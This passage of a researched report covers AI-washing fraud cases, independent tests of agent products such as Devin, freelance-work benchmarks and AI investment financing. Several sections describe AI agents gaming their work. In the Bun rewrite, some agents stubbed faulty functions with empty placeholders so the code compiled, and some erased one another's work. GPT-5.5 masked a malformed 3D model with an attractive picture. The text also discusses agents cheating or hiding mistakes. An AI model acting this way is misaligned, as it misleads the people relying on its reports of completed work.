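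FBA Machine's history suggests that AI was mostly a new sales pitch for an existing scheme. Its owner, Bratislav Rozenfeld, had run the business since 2021 as Passive Scaling. When customers demanded refunds and sued, he renamed it in 2023, at the height of the excitement about ChatGPT, and the new marketing promised "AI-powered" tools. This doesn't show that AI brought in more customers than another new pitch would have.

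All three companies in the table accepted bans on selling business opportunities. Ascend's owners did so without admitting liability (Midpage, *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures Inc*, 2025). The FTC will use the contents of Ascend's bank accounts and the proceeds of its owners' real estate to compensate customers, and it made similar arrangements with FBA Machine and Click Profit. It announced the kinds of assets it would collect but not their total value. The suspended judgments suggest that customers will get back only part of what they paid.

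### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay's customers stood to lose much less. The company charged around $36 every two months for a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It promised that people could sue for assault without a lawyer and quickly produce valid legal documents. It also offered to check a small firm's website for hundreds of types of legal violations, using only the owner's email address.

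DoNotPay had a real chatbot, but the FTC objected that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's and had employed no lawyers to check it. In letters to members of the public, the FTC explained that it treated the comparison with a lawyer as unsubstantiated and alleged that the claim about the website check was false or misleading. An advertiser needs evidence when it makes a claim, so DoNotPay couldn't have defended itself by pointing out that chatbots later became much better at legal work.

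DoNotPay settled for $193,000 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. It also had to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. The money would refund a year's subscription to about 900 people. The FTC did not estimate how much customers lost by relying on the documents. Someone who missed a deadline or lost a claim because of a badly drafted letter could have lost far more than the subscription price.

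### Rytr, and enforcement since 2024

Rytr, the company in the fifth Operation AI Comply case, sold a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews, among other things. The FTC complained that the software invented specific details unrelated to what the user typed, and that some subscribers had used it to produce tens of thousands of reviews. Unlike in the other cases, nobody accused the company of exaggerating what its software could do. The commissioners voted three to two to approve a settlement banning Rytr from selling any service for writing reviews, but the FTC has since reversed that decision.

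On 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled its ban on Rytr's AI review generator. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told the agency to reconsider orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first time it did so. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency also argued that Rytr had broken no law. The original complaint didn't identify any published false reviews or show that Rytr knew its customers were deceiving people. Users could also edit the drafts into honest reviews. Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the ban in 2024 and now chaired the agency, had compared the case against Rytr to blaming pencil and printer makers for false advertisements.

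Comparing the tool to a pencil is imperfect, since pencils don't make up details about a product. But someone who generates thousands of reviews could be testing the tool or running a large marketing agency, and the FTC had apparently not found out why users did it. Posting fake reviews is still illegal under a separate FTC rule that took effect in October 2024.

The agency has continued to bring cases about AI washing since the reversal, and the same order cites the DoNotPay case as an example of what it will go on doing. The law firm DLA Piper counted 13 FTC cases about AI washing between 2024 and May 2026 in *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses. The most recent involved three marketing companies that sold an "Active Listening" tool, supposedly powered by AI.

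Growth Cave, which sold business opportunities and what it called AI software, was the largest of the recent cases by alleged losses. National Law Review's *FTC Settles With Defendants Marketing Allegedly Deceptive Biz Opps* (2026) reports that the scheme allegedly cost consumers nearly $50 million, and that its chief executives must sell millions of dollars' worth of assets, including a house, to repay consumers.

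In 2021 the Supreme Court made it harder for the FTC to recover money for victims by taking away its usual way of getting refunds through the courts. The agency now generally has to show that a seller broke a specific rule, such as the Business Opportunity Rule, which requires sellers to provide a disclosure document and have evidence for any earnings claims. This may be one reason the cases rely so heavily on promises of income. Someone who bought an overhyped AI tool that came with no such promise has a weaker legal basis for a refund.

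### Trading bots and signals

Regulators have been warning small investors about AI trading schemes since at least January 2024. That month the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures and currency trading, published *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines*. The same day, the SEC issued an alert on AI and investment fraud with state regulators and the brokerage industry's own watchdog. Both agencies warned people to distrust promises of high or guaranteed returns.

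The warnings hold however good AI becomes at trading. Some professional funds make a great deal of money using machine learning to trade, but they have every reason to keep a good method to themselves, because a price difference disappears once enough people trade on it. A stranger who offers a winning method to hundreds of people in a chat group is therefore suspect.

PGI Global claimed to trade cryptocurrencies and foreign exchange, and advertised what the SEC calls a "supposed" AI-powered trading platform. Its founder, Ramil Palafox, promised returns of 0.5% to 3% a day. Reinvested daily, even the lower rate would turn $1,000 into about $6,200 in a year. According to prosecutors, more than 90,000 people around the world invested about $201 million between late 2019 and 2021. Palafox spent millions on cars, watches and homes, and paid earlier investors with later investors' money. Prosecutors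 put the losses at $62.7 million or more, an average of about $700 per investor. He pleaded guilty in 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in February 2026.

Mirror Trading International, a South African company, told members that a trading bot was earning steady profits on the bitcoin they paid in. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that the company had taken at least 29,421 bitcoin, worth more than $1.7 billion by early 2021, and misappropriated it instead of trading as promised. An American court ordered the founder, Cornelius Steynberg, to repay $1.7 billion, but he died in Brazil in 2024. Liquidators in South Africa recovered about 1,280 bitcoin, roughly 4% of what members had paid in, although some members had already withdrawn money.

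Both schemes were over before ChatGPT appeared, so the recent AI boom can't have created this kind of fraud, though later schemes seem to rely more on the boom. In May 2024 Hong Kong's securities regulator warned about Quantum AI, a suspected fraud whose only confirmed use of AI was in deepfake videos suggesting that Elon Musk had developed its trading technology.

Two alleged schemes that came to light in 2026, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Capital, recruited people through WhatsApp groups. The organisers impersonated investment advisers and offered AI trading signals, which are instructions on what to buy and when. The signals did not exist, and investors who tried to withdraw their money could not. Cryptoaiml allegedly took about $12.5 million from more than 300 investors, or around $40,000 each on average.

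The SEC described a very similar scheme in December 2025, when it sued three supposed crypto trading platforms and four "investment clubs", one of them named AI Wealth. Social media ads led people into group chats, where people posing as finance professionals built trust by sharing tips they said came from AI, then told members to open accounts on the platforms. No trading took place. When people tried to withdraw their money, the platforms demanded fees first, so some victims paid twice. The SEC put the losses at $14 million or more.

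Looking at the results, the most natural check, doesn't expose a fake platform because its owner can make them up. Suppose a woman deposits $5,000 and a month later the website shows $9,000, a figure its owner typed in. She thinks she has tested the signals with her own money and found that they work, so she adds another $30,000. Until she asks for the money back, she still feels rich, like the victim in Galbraith's account of embezzlement. She could protect herself by looking up the adviser's firm in an official register and calling the number listed there, because impersonators can copy a name and a photograph but can't answer the firm's phone.

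### An experiment on false claims

*AI-washing* suggests that customers may not punish companies for false claims, though such punishment might deter those claims. Its consumer experiment found that boasting about using AI drew no moral penalty. The experiment had 401 participants and four versions of a company, which claimed or denied using AI, either truthfully or falsely. Participants judged the company's morality and said how they felt about it and whether they would buy from it.

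Participants judged companies more harshly only when the companies hid their AI use, apparently because participants felt betrayed. People who discover hidden AI may feel tricked into dealing with a machine.

With about 100 people in each group, the experiment would usually detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but could easily miss a smaller one. Finding no effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Participants reported their sense of betrayal and their moral judgments in the same study, so the results can't establish that one caused the other. Most importantly, none of them had paid $30,000 for the product. Air AI's customers were angry, but they complained mostly about lost money and missing refunds. If people really don't mind false boasts until they lose money, a company's reputation will suffer too late to protect its first few hundred customers.

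### What the losses meant to households

The median American household had a pre-tax income of about $83,700 in 2024, according to the Census Bureau. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances found that the median family with a bank account had $8,000 in it. The average loss on a Click Profit store equalled nearly nine months of the median household's income and more than seven times the median bank balance. The average Cryptoaiml investor lost about six months' income. Air AI's cheapest Access Card cost about two months' income, and its most expensive licence cost more than a year's.

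Several of Air AI's customers borrowed the money they spent, and the FTC found Click Profit customers with heavy credit card debt and unsold stock. Other buyers may have found their losses easier to bear, since people who spend this much on a business are probably richer than average. PGI's average loss of $700 includes people who got all their money back, so others must have lost a good deal more.

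The known cases cover only a small part of the harm. Keith Anderson, a former FTC economist, estimated in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021) that fewer than 5% of victims complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau. Some are embarrassed, and others may not know they were cheated. A customer who fell behind in Air AI's coaching programme could easily have blamed herself when her business failed. People who got out of a scheme like PGI's early with a profit have no reason to complain.

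Multiplying reported losses by 20 would overstate the total, though, because people who lose a lot are more likely to report it. Americans reported about $10 billion in fraud losses for 2023, and the FTC estimated the true figure at between $24 billion and $158 billion, depending mainly on how often it assumed that large losses go unreported. The FTC doesn't publish a separate total for schemes that used AI as their selling point, so their share of either figure is unknown.

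These figures leave out people who lose money on lawful hype, such as those who bought Allbirds shares at the height of the excitement, because they have no false statement to report.

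## What tests of autonomous agent products found

Air AI's customers paid thousands of dollars for a phone agent that, according to the FTC, often couldn't place a call. Companies not accused of fraud also sold agents in the same period, and independent reviewers tested some of them. Each test result applies only to the version customers could buy at the time, since agents that failed at most jobs in 2024 could do many of them by 2026.

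### Two gadgets that promised to replace apps

In January 2024 the Californian startup Rabbit announced the R1, an orange pocket device that cost $199 and needed no subscription. Its founder, Jesse Lyu, said it ran on a "large action model" that had learned to use apps by watching people use them. In the launch video he used it to order a pizza and a ride. Rabbit sold the first 10,000 in a day, and orders eventually passed 100,000, worth about $20 million.

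The R1 that shipped in April connected to four services: Spotify, Uber, the food-delivery app DoorDash and the image generator Midjourney. Reviewers reported that requests often failed and that the battery ran down within hours. David Pierce of The Verge gave it three out of ten. Critics who examined leaked code argued that the connections were ordinary scripts written for each website, which would make the R1 a case of agent washing. Rabbit defended its technology. In October 2024 it released an agent that could attempt tasks on any website, though slowly and with many mistakes. By then, only about 5,000 people were using the device daily, according to press reports of an interview with Lyu.

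Humane, founded by two former Apple employees, had raised about $230 million. Its AI Pin cost $699 plus $24 a month. The device clipped to a shirt, answered spoken questions, and projected text onto the wearer's palm. Humane presented it as a way to leave the phone at home. Reviewers in April 2024 found that it was slow, overheated, and often gave wrong answers. Pierce gave it four out of ten, and the video reviewer Marques Brownlee called it the worst product he had ever reviewed.

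Humane hoped to sell 100,000 Pins in the first year but had about 10,000 orders when the reviews appeared. The Verge later reported that customers returned more Pins than they bought between May and August. In February 2025 HP bought most of Humane's assets for $116 million, and ten days later Humane switched off the servers that the Pin needed to answer questions. Only customers who had bought a Pin in roughly the previous 90 days could get a refund. Someone who bought one in April 2024 and paid for ten months of service had spent about $940.

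R1 owners fared better because Rabbit kept running and updating the service. No regulator appears to have accused either company of fraud, and both shipped a real product.

Pin sales collapsed once reviews appeared, which suggests that independent testing protects buyers who wait for it. But most R1 buyers ordered before any reviewer had the device. That fits the theory that people skip checks that take too much time or effort, because waiting three months for a review may not seem worthwhile for a $199 gadget that many people are talking about.

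### Devin and the Upwork video

In March 2024, the startup Cognition launched a more serious product, Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. Cognition said Devin could plan and carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions. A launch video appeared to show Devin completing a paid job from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers.

Carl Brown, a software developer, tried the same job and published his own video. According to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*, he finished in 36 minutes, while Devin failed after six hours. Brown also argued that the client had asked for instructions for running existing software on a rented server, which Devin hadn't delivered, and that some of the errors Devin fixed in its video were in files it had created itself. Viewers who hadn't read the job description would have seen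 an agent finding and fixing bugs.

Cognition also published a much more modest figure for Devin, which fixed 13.86% of the problems without help on a standard test made from real bug reports. That was about three times the rate of earlier systems, but it left roughly six in seven problems unsolved.

Answer.AI, a small research lab, ran the most detailed independent trial of Devin. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reports that Devin succeeded at three of 20 tasks taken from the lab's own work and failed at 14, while the other three were inconclusive. In the first two tasks, both successful, Devin copied data from one online service into a spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human attention, and built a tool for tracking planets while its user sent instructions by phone. Only one of the other 18 succeeded. All nine tasks that involved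 existing code, on which software engineers spend much of their time, failed or were inconclusive.

When Devin failed, the team lost time as well as the subscription fee. When they unknowingly asked for something that a hosting service didn't support, Devin spent over a day trying to do it and made up features that the service didn't have. One engineer worked with Devin for several hours on a new feature, gave up, and wrote it himself in about 90 minutes. The team also couldn't predict which tasks Devin would complete, so they couldn't limit it to those.

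Three successes in 20 is 15%, close to the 13.86% that Cognition reported. The match is partly luck, since the tasks were different and another 20 could easily have given 5% or 35%. But it suggests that Cognition's published test result was a better guide to the product than its name or video.

Another early user, an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, had similar results. His *Testing Devin* (2024) reports one complete success and one partial success in ten tasks, at a cost of $212. He had changed his mind by *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), which calls $500 a month a good investment and compares Devin to having three to five interns for each engineer. Devin still failed when a task became slightly more complex. Because somebody had to finish the interns' work, one engineer could supervise about five at most.

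Cognition's *Devin annual performance review 2025* reports that the share of Devin's code changes that customers accepted doubled in a year. The product had surely improved, but the acceptance rate also reflects customers learning which tasks to give it.

### How to test a whole job

Many AI tests consist of questions with known answers. In a benchmark of whole jobs, an agent gets the instructions and files that a worker would get, works without help, and is judged on what it hands in.

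Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company to test AI agents. Its websites include project-management software, a code repository, shared files and a chat system. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a later benchmark that extends it, explains that other language models play the employees, so an agent may have to ask a colleague for information. A program checks the agent's work at several checkpoints and gives partial credit. Xu and colleagues reserve half of the score for finishing the whole job, so an agent that passes three of four equal checkpoints gets half of 75%, or 37.5%.

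In the first version of the paper, from December 2024, the best agent completed 24% of the tasks. The top score rose to 30% after Xu and colleagues added newer models in 2025. Some agents got stuck on pop-up windows. One couldn't find the person it needed in the chat system, so it gave another user that person's name. These scores are too old to describe the agents on sale in late 2026.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real projects, mostly from experienced Upwork freelancers, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The projects include animations, building plans, product designs, music and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.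 The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with one another about 94% of the time.

Manus, the best of the first six agents tested, completed six of 240 projects successfully in October 2025, an automation rate of 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. The agents produced corrupted or empty files, drawings made of basic shapes, and in one case an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. They did better at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

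Scores have risen quickly since then. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In early July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the 16.1% figure covered only 218 projects, because the American government had restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. The 15.8% figure matches 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators presumably ran the remaining projects when access returned. A sample of 240 leaves an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way.

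The July agents also had more resources. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, but Fable 5 had up to $150 and 24 hours, along with more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised its work. Some of the increase therefore comes from the set-up, although a customer could use the same one. If an agent spends $150 on a job that a freelancer would do for $200, the saving is small, especially since most attempts fail.

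The standard is also demanding. A second freelancer wouldn't always match the first, so humans would probably score below 100% too. But the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, where agents might do worse.

Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* doesn't list the strongest models released since July, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those models do very well on some other tests of professional work. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best score on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, law and consulting is 75.5%, from Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. Those tasks are mostly documents and spreadsheets, which suit language models much better than animation does. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its model scores 75% on professional work, while a rival could truthfully say that the best agent fails five freelance jobs in six.

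High scores on these tests would still leave some doubt about whether agents could do the work of whole professions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Their employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, has also tried models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

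### Why a 95% success rate can mean mostly failed jobs

Suppose the invoice service's agent needs 20 steps to deal with an awkward invoice and gets each step right 95% of the time. If any mistake ruins the job, its chance of success is 0.95 multiplied together 20 times, or about 36%. The seller could truthfully advertise "95% accuracy" even though the agent fails at nearly two jobs in three. At 99% per step, it would succeed about 82% of the time.

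An agent can recover if it notices a mistake and tries again. In the last two rows of this table, the agent gets one retry for each mistake it notices, and each retry has the same 95% chance of success.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 95%, and the agent notices half its mistakes | 88% | 59% | 7% |
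| 95%, and the agent notices all its mistakes | 99% | 95% | 78% |

Noticing every mistake raises the 20-step success rate from 36% to 95%, a larger gain than raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% would bring. Checking is therefore at least as important as skill. Cognition's phrase about thousands of decisions was an ambitious promise because, even at 99.9% per decision, an agent that can't correct itself would complete a 1,000-decision job only 37% of the time.

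A five-step demonstration hides most of these failures, because an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete all five about three times in four. A seller who records three attempts by that agent at the full 20-step job has a 74% chance of getting at least one without errors. Testing on ten ordinary invoices would be more informative, since an agent with 95% accuracy per step would complete about four of them and one with 99% about eight.

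This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely, which is rarely true. If errors accumulated with length, agents should fail more often on longer projects, but the Center for AI Safety found that they were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken the freelancer longer. Human hours are a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes. Current models can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, yet may fail completely at transcribing a short piece of music. A buyer therefore can't infer the failure rate from the length of a job and has to test the agent on the kind of job she needs done.

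Self-checking helps only if the checker is good. The second agent that criticised Fable 5's work improved the results, because agents tend to be too optimistic about what they have produced. But when the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, almost three times the true figure. For one project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive AI-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom alongside a crude, malformed 3D model. Catching this meant opening the 3D model in the right software, which the AI judge couldn't do reliably and a busy customer might not do.

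Some steps also can't be repeated. An agent that pays the wrong supplier may notice immediately and still not get the money back.

### Gartner's 130 vendors

In June 2025, Gartner estimated that only about 130 agent vendors were real and predicted that businesses would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that these projects will "fail", but Gartner expected companies to cancel them because of rising costs, unclear business value or weak risk controls. A company might cancel a working project because it costs too much.

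Gartner published no method for either the estimate or the forecast. Counting the real vendors would mean checking thousands of products, or at least their documentation, against a fixed definition of an agent, and Gartner published no list. The announcement did include a poll of about 3,400 Gartner webinar attendees on how much their organisations had invested in agents, but those answers can't be used to predict how many projects will be cancelled. The forecast may be a reasonable judgment by analysts who talk to many companies, but an outsider can't check it. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how often companies abandon ordinary software projects.

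Gartner advises both the companies that supply technology and those that buy it. It has warned that most agents are fake and predicted that agents will soon be everywhere, and both claims give buyers a reason to pay for help in choosing. The Stack lists its more optimistic forecasts, that agents would make 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028 and resolve 80% of common customer-service problems by 2029. These are consistent with the warning, since many projects can fail while a few succeed on a large scale, but they also mean that Gartner will be able to point to a correct forecast whatever happens.

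By May 2026 Gartner's warning had become more specific. It told supply-chain managers that most so-called agent features in planning software interpreted questions, made recommendations or held conversations, and did little to change how the software reached decisions. It recommended agents for frequent tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as adjusting reorder settings, and advised against using them to negotiate with other companies before 2027. It said vendors who promised fully autonomous planning before 2027 were overstating what was possible. This guidance is more useful than the figure of 130 because a buyer can test a product against it. The deadline for the 40% forecast is a year away, and Gartner doesn't seem to have published a count of cancellations yet.

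### What agents could do by late 2026

Some of what Cognition promised in 2024 has since come true. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, estimated that a small team would have needed a year, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* suggests that such projects usually take about 18 months with luck.

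Sumner's method depended on checking the agents' work. He first had agents translate three of the 1,448 files as a trial. For each file, one agent wrote the new version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, so its justifications didn't sway them. At the busiest stage, 64 agents worked at once, fixing about 16,000 compilation errors. Bun also had automatic tests with about a million individual checks, written in a language that the translation didn't affect. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and every test passed within the 11 days.

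The agents still made some strange mistakes. Early on, several used commands that set aside or erased one another's work. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders, which technically satisfied the request. He corrected the instructions and monitored the process for most of the 11 days, so this was one expert using agents to do the work of a team rather than the kind of autonomous engineer Cognition had described.

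Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, so he had a reason to present the project favourably. But Willison (2026), an outside software developer, examined the copy of Anthropic's coding tool on his own computer and found evidence that it was already running the new version. Sumner says hardly any users noticed the change.

Translating a program suits agents unusually well because the old program defines exactly what the new one should do and tests reveal most of the mistakes. A freelance animation has no such test, which probably explains much of the gap between the Bun and Remote Labor Index results.

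Consumers can also buy something much closer to what Rabbit and Humane advertised. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, fill in forms and, with the user's approval, place orders. It completed 1.3% of the projects in the first round of tests by Mazeika and colleagues, but those projects included work such as animating an advertisement, which is much harder than ordering a pizza. Buyers would learn more from figures on how often such agents complete ordinary errands correctly.

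Commentators are enthusiastic about the strongest models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for long and difficult tasks, though he thinks most people would hardly notice a difference from the cheaper Opus 5.5 in everyday use. Epoch judged the same model an excellent agent for hard, well-defined problems but thought it fell short as an employee.

Cheating is a different kind of failure, which buyers may find harder to spot. The definition used by NIST, the American standards agency, includes completing a test with information the agent wasn't meant to have. NIST found such cases by having a program search the records of earlier tests and people confirm each one, and it warns that the program may have missed some. Customers who see only the finished work have even less information. GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom and the empty placeholders in Bun were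 similar shortcuts, and in both cases someone had to look beyond the result to notice.

Cheating also undermines the assumption that retries make agents more reliable. An agent that notices and corrects its mistake improves the odds of a correct result, but one that changes the record to hide the mistake makes them worse, because nobody else will look for it. If the invoice agent cheated on 1% of jobs, an accountant who gave it 100 invoices a day would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one falsified result on any given day.

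### Claims that were early and claims that were false

The 2024 agent products are best judged by comparing what the seller said they could do with what they did on the day of sale. Agents do now write large programs and place orders, so a defender could fairly argue that the sceptics were wrong about the technology and that Cognition and Rabbit were perhaps just early. This progress doesn't settle whether a particular customer got what she paid for.

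A company that said in 2024 that agents would write most software within a few years was making a forecast, which may turn out to be right, late or wrong. If the company believed it, it wasn't a false statement about a product. But "Our agent completed this freelance job" is a claim about something that has already happened, so later progress can't make it true. The alleged deception at Nate involved this kind of claim. A shopping agent in 2026 might well reach the automation rate that Nate's founder quoted in 2020, but according to the SEC, his software completed virtually none of the orders at the time. Similarly, better speech recognition today doesn't change who was taking Presto's drive-through orders.

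Marketing blurs the difference between a product and a plan by describing plans in the present tense. Rabbit's "large action model" seems to have been partly a product and partly a plan, and customers paid full price for both. Cognition's marketing is easier to defend. "AI software engineer" is vague enough to be close to puffery, and anyone who read the 13.86% figure had a fair idea of what to expect. Brown's complaint about the video is more serious, because it concerns a specific job that others could repeat.

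A forecast can also be dishonest. A founder who promises full automation by next year, while her engineers tell her it will take five years, is misrepresenting what she believes. This is hard to prove without internal messages, which most buyers will never see.

Investors buy a share in a company's future, and those who backed Cognition in March 2024 did very well, since its September 2025 funding round valued it at $10.2 billion. The Answer.AI engineers needed working code right away and lost hours on Cognition's agent. Customers who pay early for promised features also risk the company failing before it delivers them. Better language models could have made the AI Pin much more useful in 2026, but Humane had turned off its servers in February 2025. A customer who paid for the working features at delivery, and for the rest only when they arrived, would have lost much less.

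## Is there an AI bubble, and does hype feed it? The market-wide data

The founders in the fraud cases raised tens of millions of dollars each. The whole AI boom absorbs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and most of that goes to companies nobody accuses of lying about their products. Whether there is a bubble therefore depends mainly on whether future profits will justify the spending.

### Where the money comes from

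Crunchbase, a firm that tracks startup funding, estimated that AI companies took about half of the world's venture capital in 2025, up from about a third in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026 their share jumped to about 80%, or $242 billion out of $300 billion. The jump came from four companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the self-driving car firm Waymo, which raised $188 billion between them. Other AI startups still raised $54 billion, but without the four large deals AI's share would have been 48%, about the same as the year before.

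Large technology companies spend more than that themselves. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them, up from about $410 billion in 2025. These four are the main hyperscalers, companies that run computing on a vast scale for themselves and their customers. They generated nearly $600 billion in cash in 2025, so the plans would use most of the cash they bring in, and they have begun to borrow heavily.

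The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all investment-grade bonds, meaning those from companies with good credit ratings. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts the share at about 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market* (2026), an article by The Culled Criterion, an AI-assisted news site.

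The Federal Reserve counts a wider group of borrowers. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that AI-related debt issued in 2026 had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a lower estimate for 2026 and explains that such totals differ partly because of what they include. The Fed's total, for example, leaves out some privately placed debt.

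*美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of the Fed's report, states that AI borrowing now makes up about 31% of investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies. The Fed's figure is compatible with the Bank of England's 8% because it excludes banks, which issue a large part of the world's bonds, and includes more AI borrowers.

The Bank of England also estimates that six hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) have debts and commitments of just over $4 trillion (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). The total includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). Most of it isn't debt in the usual sense, and it isn't a loss. The Fed's breakdown for a slightly different group of seven companies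 is more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets, more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't begun, and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts.

A company can build a data centre without reporting the debt, as a deal Meta made in October 2025 shows. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a separate company to build a site in Louisiana. Meta kept a 20% stake, and the new company borrowed about $27 billion. Meta rents the site and has promised to cover part of any fall in its value if it leaves. The lenders relied on Meta's promises, even though the borrowing doesn't appear as Meta's debt.

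### The falls of November 2026

On 12 November Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, announced that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned with immediate effect. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell as much as 14% at the open and closed 4.3% down. Two rival chip firms, AMD and Broadcom, rose by more than 5%, so some investors seemed to be moving money within AI rather than withdrawing it.

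The following week was worse. That Monday the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell by 626 points (Dittman, *Nasdaq Falls 626 Points to Start Nvidia-Anthropic Week*, 2026), or about 2.5%. Over the whole week, the companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion in value, probably around a tenth of the total. Prices had partly recovered by 25 November, when technology shares fell again and Nvidia dropped 7% (ABC News, *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%*, 2026).

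The Bank of England thinks hedge funds made some of these falls larger by cutting their borrowing, but it saw little effect on other markets. Falls of this size also happen in years when nobody talks about a bubble, so they are weak evidence for or against one.

### When a supplier funds its own customer

In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of investment from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank, with part of Amazon's money subject to conditions. OpenAI rents computing power from Amazon and uses Nvidia's chips, so some of the money will return to its investors as sales, an arrangement known as circular financing.

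Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a young company that rents out computing power. The customer spends it all on chips, which cost the chip maker $3 billion to make and should last five years. If the customer finds no business for a year, the accounts then look like this.

| In billions of dollars | Chip maker | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Cash received | 10 for the chips | 10 from the chip maker |
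| Cash paid out | 10 for the stake, 3 to make the chips | 10 for the chips |
| Reported sales | 10 | 0 |
| Reported profit or loss | 7 profit | 2 loss (a fifth of the chips' cost) |
| Reported assets | A stake worth 10 | Chips worth 8 |

The chip maker has reported $7 billion of profit, although it has $3 billion less cash than before and nobody outside the pair has paid for anything. If investors value it at 30 times its profits, the deal has added $210 billion to its market value.

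The arrangement can still work. If outsiders rent the chips for $4 billion a year, and power and staff cost $1 billion a year, the customer has $15 billion left after five years, on chips that cost $10 billion. If outside revenue never arrives, the customer fails and the chip maker writes off its stake. Its $7 billion profit on the chips and $10 billion loss on the stake leave a net loss of $3 billion, the cost of making the chips. A large company could easily bear that, but its shareholders could lose the whole $210 billion, since the sale won't happen again.

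If the customer also borrows, lenders bear part of the loss when it fails. Suppose the customer uses the chip maker's $10 billion to persuade lenders to add $20 billion, then buys $30 billion of chips that cost $9 billion to make. To reassure the lenders, the chip maker guarantees that the chips will resell for at least $12 billion. The customer fails, the chips sell for $4 billion, and the chip maker pays the missing $8 billion. The chip maker has received $30 billion and paid out $27 billion ($10 billion to the customer, $9 billion to make the chips and $8 billion under the guarantee), so it is $3 billion ahead. The lenders get back $12 billion of their $20 billion. A supplier with high profit margins may find such deals worthwhile even if many of its customers fail.

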